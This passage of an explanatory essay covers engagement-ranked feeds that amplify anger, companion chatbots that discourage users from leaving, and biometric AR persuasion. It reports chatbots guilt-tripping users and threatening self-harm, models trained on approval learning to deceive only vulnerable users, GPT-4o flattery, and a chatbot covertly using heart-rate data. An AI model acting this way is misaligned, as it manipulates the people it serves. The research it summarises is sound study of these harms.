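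Feeds may affect political opinions differently. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2023 in which 4,965 X users were paid to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not significantly affect well-being or hostility between partisans. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on users' views.

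The researchers explain the difference by noting that the algorithm led some people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. A brief change in what people see can have lasting effects if it leads them to change whom they follow. Participants knew which feed they were using, so the experiment tested X's influence under normal conditions, not the effect of a hidden change.

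### How ranking for engagement raises anger

Feeds can stir up anger even if nobody wants them to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for two minutes. A simple version of such a system gives each post the score

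score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

where each P is the predicted chance that the user will respond in that way, and each w is the importance the company gives to that response. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 15. A friend's holiday photograph with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175. An infuriating political post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47, so it goes first. The formula has no term for anger, but it favours posts that make people angry enough to answer. (Chatbots trained on user approval can pick up flattery in a similar way.)

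In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's real algorithm on 806 users by comparing the first ten tweets it chose for each person with the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Users rated the algorithm's tweets as angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). They also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, which is evidence that it was not just giving them what they wanted.

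For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used an AI model to detect the same values in posts. The "For You" feed tended to promote posts that clashed with what each user said they valued. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. Their replies matched less well, and on average, Democrats' replies went slightly against their values.

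Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes this result imprecisely when it says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers' explanation, in Fast Company Middle East, is that likes are common and replies are rare, but X's algorithm gives replies much more weight. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue again, creating a feedback loop. The researchers observed the mismatch and the replies but did not experimentally change the weight of replies, so the loop is a likely but unproven explanation.

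*From Detection to Characterization* (2026) used language models to find "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, among 34.5 million posts on Japanese X. About 52 per cent of replies to ragebait were negative, compared with 21 per cent of replies to other posts. A system that counts replies regardless of tone would treat that anger as interest.

### When the operator chooses the emotion

Someone who controls the ranking could also aim for an emotion directly, by adding a term to the score:

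score = engagement + λ × P(the post makes this user angry)

When λ is zero, anger is only a side effect of the ranking. A positive λ raises anger even where this reduces engagement, and a negative λ lowers anger. The operator could set a different λ for each user, or use a nonzero λ only in one region during the week before an election. A company that learns its ranking makes people angry and leaves it unchanged is an intermediate case, because it did not set out to cause anger but has chosen to let it continue.

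The necessary tools exist. Facebook's 2012 experiment selected posts by emotion within the News Feed, and Piccardi and colleagues did something similar from outside a platform, using a language model. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets users set how much weight their feed gives to various values. A platform's owner, an employee with access to the ranking software, or an intruder could set such weights for everyone without telling them. An outside political consultancy such as Cambridge Analytica has much less control, because it has to buy advertisements or get its own posts noticed.

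X appears to have used its control over users' feeds to reduce anger. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said it had cut recommendations of ragebait by an order of magnitude after the PNAS study, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). If he is right, the company could increase those recommendations again.

The experiments give some idea of what someone misusing a feed could achieve. Adding 11 hostile posts a day raised momentary anger by 5 points out of 100, and Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in how much people used X. A platform's owner could therefore make feeds more hostile without an obvious loss of business. Researchers have not published any experiment in which they tried to make people as angry as possible for months or looked for the users who would react most strongly, and they could hardly do so ethically.

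Outsiders would struggle to detect deliberate misuse. Platforms routinely run large experiments on their users, which *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes as typically undisclosed and impossible to reproduce. Independent researchers can recruit volunteers and record their feeds, but a sample of a few hundred people across a country would probably miss a change aimed at one town.

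A clear pattern in those feeds does not show whether anyone intended it. Gauthier and colleagues found that X promoted conservative content under Elon Musk, who publicly endorsed Donald Trump about a year after their experiment. Musk may not have ordered this, since an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the platform. To distinguish a side effect from a deliberate choice, investigators would need the company's internal records of who changed the ranking and why.

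## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

A companion chatbot is a chatbot sold or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and some people treat general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way. A companion chatbot writes its own messages to one person, who may have confided in it for months, whereas a social network mostly chooses among posts other people wrote. The chatbot's maker often earns more if that person stays longer.

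The interests of user and company clearly diverge when the user decides to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied that moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

### How popular apps answered a goodbye

In a preliminary study of three companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users typed a goodbye before leaving, and did so more often after long conversations. They then tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app. After the app's fourth reply, the researchers sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the response. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so the app could not draw on earlier chats. No real users took part in this test, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes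 as "real farewells".

Two of the researchers read the answers and looked for six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting that the user will miss something
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if left alone
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59 per cent of its answers and Talkie in 57 per cent. The figure was 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.AI and 13.5 per cent for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and well-being, never used any. The widely quoted average of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31 per cent.

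"Leaving too soon" was the most common tactic, appearing in 34 per cent of the manipulative answers. Neediness appeared in 21 per cent, pressure to answer in 20, hints of something missed in 16 and restraint in 13. Only 3 per cent ignored the goodbye. (These add up to more than 100 because some answers combined tactics.)

Some of the differences between apps may come from the characters tested rather than from company policy. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a clingy character will act that way on any app.

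### How much longer people stayed

To test whether such messages work, the researchers had 1,161 people each talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a pop-up marked the end of the required time, participants sent one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep talking for up to ten minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but did not know this beforehand.

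The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which other people read one of these answers and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something missed | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
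| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people significantly longer than the neutral one. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie mentioned having "one more thing" to say (d = 1.02 for time). The headline claim that these tactics boost engagement "up to 14x" comes from the hint, after which people sent an average of 3.60 messages, almost 15 times more than the 0.23 they sent after the neutral farewell. The ratio is so large because a neutral farewell gives people almost no reason to reply. The hint added about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation.

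Many of the extra messages were second goodbyes. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative message, and in about 75 per cent of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. The experimenters had also told participants to say the first goodbye, so the experiment measured how long people stay after an instructed goodbye. This may differ from how well a chatbot can keep someone who wants to leave.

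A rough calculation suggests how much these tactics add to ordinary use. Suppose a quarter of conversations end with a goodbye, 37 per cent of goodbyes get a manipulative answer, and each such answer adds between 26 and 82 seconds. The average conversation then becomes longer by

0.25 × 0.37 × (26 to 82) ≈ 2 to 8 seconds.

This is a small gain for a company and a small loss for most users. The tactics would matter more if they worked better on people who have long been attached to a chatbot, but this experiment did not include such people.

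### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. Anger helped explain why all five tactics led people to write more messages and words, but not why they stayed longer. Angry participants apparently wrote a quick retort and left. One called Jessie a "weirdo", and another asked whether it was threatening them. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. The analysis found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves or felt guilty.

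A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hint and the neutral farewell, and found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Participants who received the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, against 51 for the others, but their enjoyment was about the same. This supports the claim that the extra time brought no extra pleasure.

However, curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds in this analysis, while the same message had added 82 seconds in the first experiment. Politeness may explain some of the difference, since someone who hints at having one more thing to say expects to be asked what it is. The researchers classed everyone who replied to the hint as curious, because they sent messages like "Sure what is it?", but people also ask that out of courtesy. With the other tactics, between 39 and 55 per cent of those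 who replied were polite, and some reassured Jessie that it had been good company.

### People who already had a relationship with a chatbot

Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most, so unsurprisingly they felt little guilt about leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

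Guilt and obligation feature much more in these accounts. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and would not accept her answer. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said she feared he would stop talking to her once his life improved. Another woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When a third woman tried to end her relationship with a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She found this frightening even though she knew the companion was not a real person.

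Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so their study can show that such things happen, but not how often. A company may not have written the threat of suicide, because another user had created the character that made it, basing it on a character with a mental illness in a novel.

### What the tactics cost a company

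De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment tested whether these messages might drive customers away. The 1,137 participants read a short exchange on an imaginary app instead of talking to a chatbot, then rated their intention to quit the app and to criticise it to others, and whether its maker deserved to be sued.

Restraint and neediness did worst on every measure. Intention to criticise the app was 67 out of 100 for restraint and 62 for neediness, compared with 35 for a neutral farewell. The hint made no significant difference to any measure. A company could therefore use the hint, which held people longest, without obvious harm to its reputation. However, people's answers about an imaginary app may not predict their behaviour with one they have paid for.

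It is less clear whether people recognise the hint as manipulation. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), a radio-style report for Tech Policy Press, De Freitas argued that people are "not very good at detecting" it, but participants in his own experiment rated the hint as significantly more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They may have noticed only because they were asked, so the hint could still be an unrecognised influence in the sense used in subliminal research. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a later summary of the research, adds that perceiving manipulative intent reduces the pull of curiosity, so recognising the hint offers some protection.

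Knowing that the companion is a machine seems to offer users less protection. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this does not change how their brains respond. If she is right, reminding users that they are talking to an AI, as many proposed laws require, would do little to counter a manipulative goodbye.

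### How training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for

A designer could instruct a chatbot to make people feel guilty for leaving, but the behaviour can also arise without such an instruction. A language model first learns to imitate a huge amount of text, including stories about jealous lovers. Its maker then usually trains it further on feedback. The model produces many replies, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In symbols, training looks for the way of responding, π, that maximises

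E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a user's message, y is the reply that π produces, r is the score and E means the average over many conversations. If r is a user's thumbs-up, or the length of the conversation, training favours whatever earns it. A needy reply that keeps people typing scores well even if no one at the company has read it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models to earn approval from simulated users in realistic situations. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

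An invented example shows why training would lead there. Suppose 98 per cent of users approve of an honest reply 60 per cent of the time and a manipulative one 20 per cent of the time. The other 2 per cent approve of honest replies 50 per cent of the time and manipulative ones 90 per cent of the time. The average approval is then

- honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.598
- manipulative with everyone: 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.214
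- manipulative only with the vulnerable: 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.606

Selective manipulation has an advantage of less than one percentage point, but training that optimizes for approval will tend to find even a small gain if it is consistent. The manipulation is also hard to catch, because an audit like the one of companion apps, which used a scripted user who showed no sign of vulnerability, could miss it.

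The experiment used simulated people, so it shows what training can teach a model but not how often real users fall for it. A few months later, a milder version of the problem reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Its pre-release tests had not specifically looked for flattery, and trial users had seemed to like the new version.

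Training a chatbot to sound warm can have the same result as training it to win approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had a model rewrite replies to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, without changing any facts. They then trained models on the rewritten replies. Although the training did not reward wrong answers, the warmer models made more factual errors than the originals and more often agreed with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A company that only wants its chatbot to sound kind may therefore make it a worse adviser to people who are upset.

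Developers have started to test for such behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes an automated check in which one AI model reads another's conversations and flags attempts to prolong them, including cliffhangers and making users feel guilty for being away. The check makes an exception for users who have asked for a chatty companion, so it may not flag the behaviour where users are most attached.

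### Dependence over weeks

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a longer randomised trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them a text version, a version with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned participants to personal conversations, non-personal ones or any topic they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5, and time spent with other people from 0 to 5.

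On average, people who used a chatbot with a human-sounding voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. This advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly those with the neutral voice.

The clearest pattern was that heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonely may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also could not show whether four weeks with one is better or worse than four weeks without. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes similarly mixed results from a trial of this kind, with short-term relief for some people and more reliance and loneliness for heavy or emotionally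 expressive users.

Studies that question people only once have even more trouble separating cause from effect. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 16 of 22 sets of original data on people's use of conversational AI as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

Chat records have a similar limitation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, or people who want a long conversation may be more likely to turn to romance.

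### Attachment, addiction and grief

A survey described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* classed 76 per cent of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. Such figures depend on what the questionnaire counts as dependence. A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan covered in December 2026 in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, applied stricter definitions. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.

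In psychology, attachment involves wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated from them. Enjoying someone's company or talking to them every day is not enough to count as attachment. Addiction means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. Telling a chatbot about a bad day to feel better does not by itself meet that definition.

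The 12 studies in the review measured things other than attachment or addiction, so they cannot rule out either. The reviewers had also lost the records of their original search, so they do not present the 12 as a complete set. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, found the same confusion over definitions. Of eight studies on emotional dependence, five measured it as an addiction, even though they were examining something closer to attachment.

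De Freitas is more willing to speak of attachment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two abrupt changes to chatbots. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, which some users experienced as rejection by a partner. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many people found colder than GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent among Replika users and from 20 to 33 per cent among ChatGPT users. Some users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else".

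This is evidence of suffering at separation, one of the four parts of attachment. It comes from Reddit posts by enthusiasts, and the researchers analysed the posts without assessing the users' health. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can make people more resilient and does not regard it as harmful in itself, but he worries that it leaves them vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

The most serious claims appear in lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A lawsuit does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are nevertheless studying court documents for early warning signs, as Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*. The documents are useful because they describe private conversations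 that outsiders rarely see, but they will include few of the relationships that turned out well.

### Who could exploit the bond

A company that sells companionship has an obvious motive to discourage users from leaving. But the audit of farewells does not show that any company planned these tactics, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came from training, developers' instructions or some unintended effect. The mix of tactics looks poorly designed for profit. About half of those recorded were neediness, pressure or restraint, which all made people more inclined to quit. The hint, which worked best and provoked the least backlash, made up only about one in seven. A company that carefully optimised its farewells would presumably reverse those proportions, and users would complain less.

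Other features are easier to trace to a decision. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, recorded 100 cases in which the apps presented or restricted choices in ways likely to harm the user. Every app evaluated had default settings that led users to lose money, time or privacy. Still, the evaluators sometimes disagreed about when an ordinary sales technique becomes manipulative.

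OpenAI, by contrast, sold a general assistant in April 2025, did not set out to make people dependent on flattery, and withdrew the update within days. Other makers of general assistants run the same risk because, Lindahl reports, many people who start with practical tasks turn to a chatbot for emotional support within a few days. Removing warmth later can hurt users who rely on it, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed, and gives the company a commercial reason to restore it.

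An outsider could exploit a user's existing bond with a companion chatbot. A romance fraudster has to spend weeks winning a victim's trust, but someone who took over a companion's account, or who wrote a popular character and later changed its instructions, would already have that trust. None of the experiments tested this, but an exchange between one of Chen and Hiniker's participants and her companion suggests how it might work. Lonely on a trip, she sent it a photograph of where she was, and it recommended a nearby restaurant where it claimed to have eaten with colleagues. She knew the story was made up, but she later found the restaurant. If someone had paid for that recommendation, she would have had no way to tell.

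## Glasses and assistants that read reactions and respond to them

A companion chatbot has only its user's messages to work with, while smart glasses can also record where the wearer is, what they look at and, in some models, how fast their heart is beating. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, warns that an AI system could use such readings to steer the wearer from moment to moment. Louis Rosenberg, who built an early augmented-reality system for the US Air Force in the 1990s, describes what he expects the technology to make possible and reports no experiment.

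### The thermostat and the coffeehouse

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated sights and sounds to a person's real surroundings. Rosenberg explains its danger using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system in a desired state. His example is home heating. The homeowner sets a target temperature, a thermometer acts as the sensor, and the thermostat is the controller that switches the heater on and off. What the controller responds to is the error signal:

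error = target − measurement

If the target is 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 18, the error is 2 degrees, and the heater runs until the error disappears.

Rosenberg imagines a man wearing AR glasses in a coffeehouse. The man is thinking of buying a car, and a sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to influence him. While he is looking away, the software places a lifelike couple at the next table, and he takes them for other customers. They chat about nothing in particular until his gaze or a slight smile shows that he is listening, then mention how happy they are with their new car. They talk about performance if he pays more attention when they mention the engine, and drop the sound system if his attention fades when they bring it up.

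The target here is for the man to want the car. The sensors are the cameras, microphones and eye trackers in his glasses, perhaps with a heart-rate monitor, and the controller is a generative AI model that writes the couple's lines. The error signal would be the gap between how much he wants the car and how much the sponsor would like him to want it. No sensor can measure that desire directly, as a thermostat's thermometer measures temperature, so the controller has to estimate it from signs such as gaze and pupil size.

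This scene combines two kinds of hidden influence. The man doesn't notice that the couple are an alteration of the room, and he doesn't recognise that their conversation is influencing his choice. The technologies involved are at very different stages of development.

| Part of the scene | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Glasses that track the eyes and measure heart rate | Product |
| Headsets that blend virtual objects convincingly into a room | Product |
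| AI that holds a spoken conversation and adapts to the replies | Product |
| Estimating broad feelings from sensors in glasses | Laboratory result |
| A chatbot that persuades better when it receives bodily signals | Laboratory result from one small experiment |
| Lifelike strangers added to a café by ordinary-looking glasses | Forecast |
| The complete loop, run on customers for a sponsor | Forecast |

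### What glasses can sense and show

Alibaba's Qwen N1 Pro glasses have sensors for heart rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature, and an eye-tracking camera less than two millimetres across, according to *Smart Glasses Want to Be the Next Gadget* (Pero, 2026). Wearers can control the glasses with their eyes, and the eye tracker can also warn of eye strain and fatigue. A startup called Stasis is taking orders for glasses that it says will also measure focus, with delivery planned for spring 2027. These companies present the sensors as health features, but Rosenberg's controller could use the same readings.

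A voice assistant needs no special sensor to pick up tone, pace and hesitation, because its microphone already records them. An assistant that first turns speech into text loses most of this information, while one that processes the sound directly can keep it. The information can still be ambiguous, since someone may raise their voice because they are angry or because the café is noisy.

Glasses are further from Rosenberg's scene in what they can show. He separates true AR, in which the wearer's brain accepts virtual objects as part of the room, from smart glasses that only overlay information on the view. Everything in true AR has to be consistent, though the pictures needn't be perfect. A virtual book must rest on the real desk without sinking into it, and research in the 1990s found that a delay of 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the illusion. Rosenberg thinks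 that Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 meet this standard, but both are bulky headsets that few people would wear to a coffeehouse. *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance* (Rutherford, 2026) describes a trial in November of Google's first Android XR glasses, which have no display. Such glasses could recommend a car in the wearer's ear but could not show a virtual couple at the next table.

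### How well faces reveal feelings

Software that reads emotions from faces often assumes that each emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that no facial expression is dependable enough to diagnose an emotion. They cite a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in only 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average, though that is more than chance would produce. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight gave the kind of smile that supposedly shows real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with other people.

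A useful sign of anger must also be rare when people are not angry. Most of the studies did not report this. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, told the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry, but also scowl when they are concentrating. Suppose someone is angry 10 per cent of the time and also scowls in 10 per cent of their other moments (both figures are invented). The chance that a scowl means anger is then

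(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.22

Software that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong nearly four times in five.

Later work has found more information in faces, but no simple match between expressions and emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed a much larger set of 45,231 facial reactions, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, to 2,185 videos. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite "massive individual differences" in their experiences. Both findings can hold because many small movements together can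 carry information even if no single expression is a reliable sign.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the emotion. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, on a computer tutoring system, compared face-reading software with students' own reports. The two agreed 84 per cent of the time for happiness but only 7 per cent for surprise. Face reading may work better in advertising. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* describes the link between facial expressions and feelings as moderate at best, but suggests that consumers' spontaneous reactions could be more revealing than those in artificial laboratory tasks.

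### What sensors in glasses add

Barrett and colleagues point out that bodily signals such as heart rate and blood pressure do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A person's heart may race because of fear, excitement or climbing stairs.

To test what glasses can detect, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *egoEMOTION*, recorded 43 people, mostly students, wearing Meta's Aria research glasses and several body sensors. Participants watched nine short films and did seven activities, including playing a horror game and eating foul-tasting jelly beans. After each one, they reported what they had felt by dividing 100 per cent among eight emotions and "neutral". The researchers then trained software to predict the strongest feeling of people whose recordings were not used in training.

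They scored the guesses using F1, which combines two rates: how often the software was right when it guessed fear, for example, and how many of the real cases of fear it found. If it was right half the time and found 40 per cent of the cases, F1 would be

2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.44

Signals from the glasses scored 0.46 on average out of a possible 1, against 0.11 for random guessing. Sensors for heart activity, skin conductance and breathing together scored 0.24. The software did best on disgust (0.65) and failed on excitement (0.12, slightly worse than guessing). On the easier question of whether someone felt relatively good or bad, the glasses scored 0.76, against 0.55 for guessing.

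Even these modest scores may overstate how well the glasses work. The software was tested on new people, but they watched the same films and did the same activities as the people in its training data, so it could have done well partly by recognising the activity. Head movement alone gave a score of 0.44, and people move their heads differently when painting and when playing a horror game. Jammot and colleagues reply that head movement worked better for the films, during which everyone sat and watched, than for the activities. But films differ too, for instance in brightness, which changes pupil size.

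The software also made one guess for each film or activity, using between about 48 seconds and six minutes of recording, whereas Rosenberg's controller would have to judge the man's reaction to a single remark.

### A chatbot that secretly received heart rate and pupil size

Developers have already given language models readings from wearable devices to help people manage stress or sleep better. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues tested whether such readings also make a chatbot more persuasive. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets with built-in heart sensors and eye cameras. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media.

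In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size with each reply. It also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it had neither the measurements nor the instructions. The headset looked and felt the same throughout, and the researchers did not reveal what the chatbot was receiving until halfway through the session.

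During the first half, participants rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 per cent) and 12 of 46 without it (26 per cent). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07), so the true effect could be very small. Participants gave their opinions again straight after each conversation, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

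Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing Rosenberg's loop, but it does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions. Adding sensing changed both the chatbot's data and its instructions. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions with made-up readings or another person's readings. If that version persuaded just as well, the sensors would have contributed nothing. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6 per cent of cases when the model had both data and instructions, compared with 15 per cent when it had instructions alone. The data therefore affected what the model wrote, but random figures might have done so too.

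Another possible explanation is that the chatbot seemed more persuasive with sensing on because it made more statements and asked questions less often. In that condition, 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent with sensing off. Any designer could make a chatbot ask fewer questions without using a sensor.

Telling people about the sensing may have weakened its appeal. In the second half, after they were told, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not statistically significant. But everyone was told at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also have contributed, and there was no clear sign that opinions moved less. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell" what the chatbot was doing with it. The researchers asked about suspicions only at the end, after revealing the sensing,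 so the experiment has no proper check on whether participants noticed it in the first half.

### Watching someone else be persuaded

The coffeehouse couple would also let the man hear from people who have already made up their minds. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, studied a similar technique in a text chat with 480 people in Japan. One AI agent argued for healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second agent took the participant's side and at first expressed doubts. It then either was persuaded in the third exchange or stayed unconvinced.

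People who first had a friendly chat and then saw their companion persuaded changed their attitudes by 0.625 points more, on a five-point scale, than people whose companion stayed unconvinced. The unconvinced companion clearly weakened the persuasion, since people with no companion changed 0.358 points more than those who had one. The persuaded companion may not have helped, because its advantage over no companion was only about 0.27 points and was not statistically significant. Participants also knew that the companion was an AI agent, whereas the man in the coffeehouse thinks the couple are real people.

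### Whether the loop needs to read emotions

If emotion readings are so unreliable, a controller that depends on them will often adjust in the wrong direction. Taking more readings corrects only some errors. Suppose the controller must decide whether the engine or the sound system interests the man more, and each reading of his face favours the right answer 60 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority of 25 readings would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But a man who frowns when he is interested will give the same misleading signal every time, and one overheard conversation may not provide 25 readings on each topic.

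Adapting to the individual may also add little. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine facts about the reader, and the messages worked no better on average than a well-written general one. Messages matched to people's personalities did better in some other studies. Reading someone's pulse would be worthwhile only if messages adapted to it persuaded better than a good general argument.

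A loop can do without emotions, though, if it has records of what people do. Rosenberg expects platforms to record how each user responded to earlier attempts and learn which tactics work on them. A purchase is better feedback than a smile because it is exactly what the sponsor wants. Social networks already rank posts by predicted clicks and replies, and the chatbots that Williams and Carroll trained learned to manipulate simulated users from approval ratings alone. (MindPilot's loop for changing feelings also worked from people's ratings, not their brain signals.)

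Purchases are too rare to guide a single conversation, however. If one sales pitch persuades 5 per cent of people to buy and another persuades 6 per cent, a company needs roughly

16 × 0.055 × 0.945 / 0.01² ≈ 8,300

people per pitch to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A platform with millions of users could do this easily and then use the better pitch on everyone. It could not learn from one man's car purchases which remark to make next.

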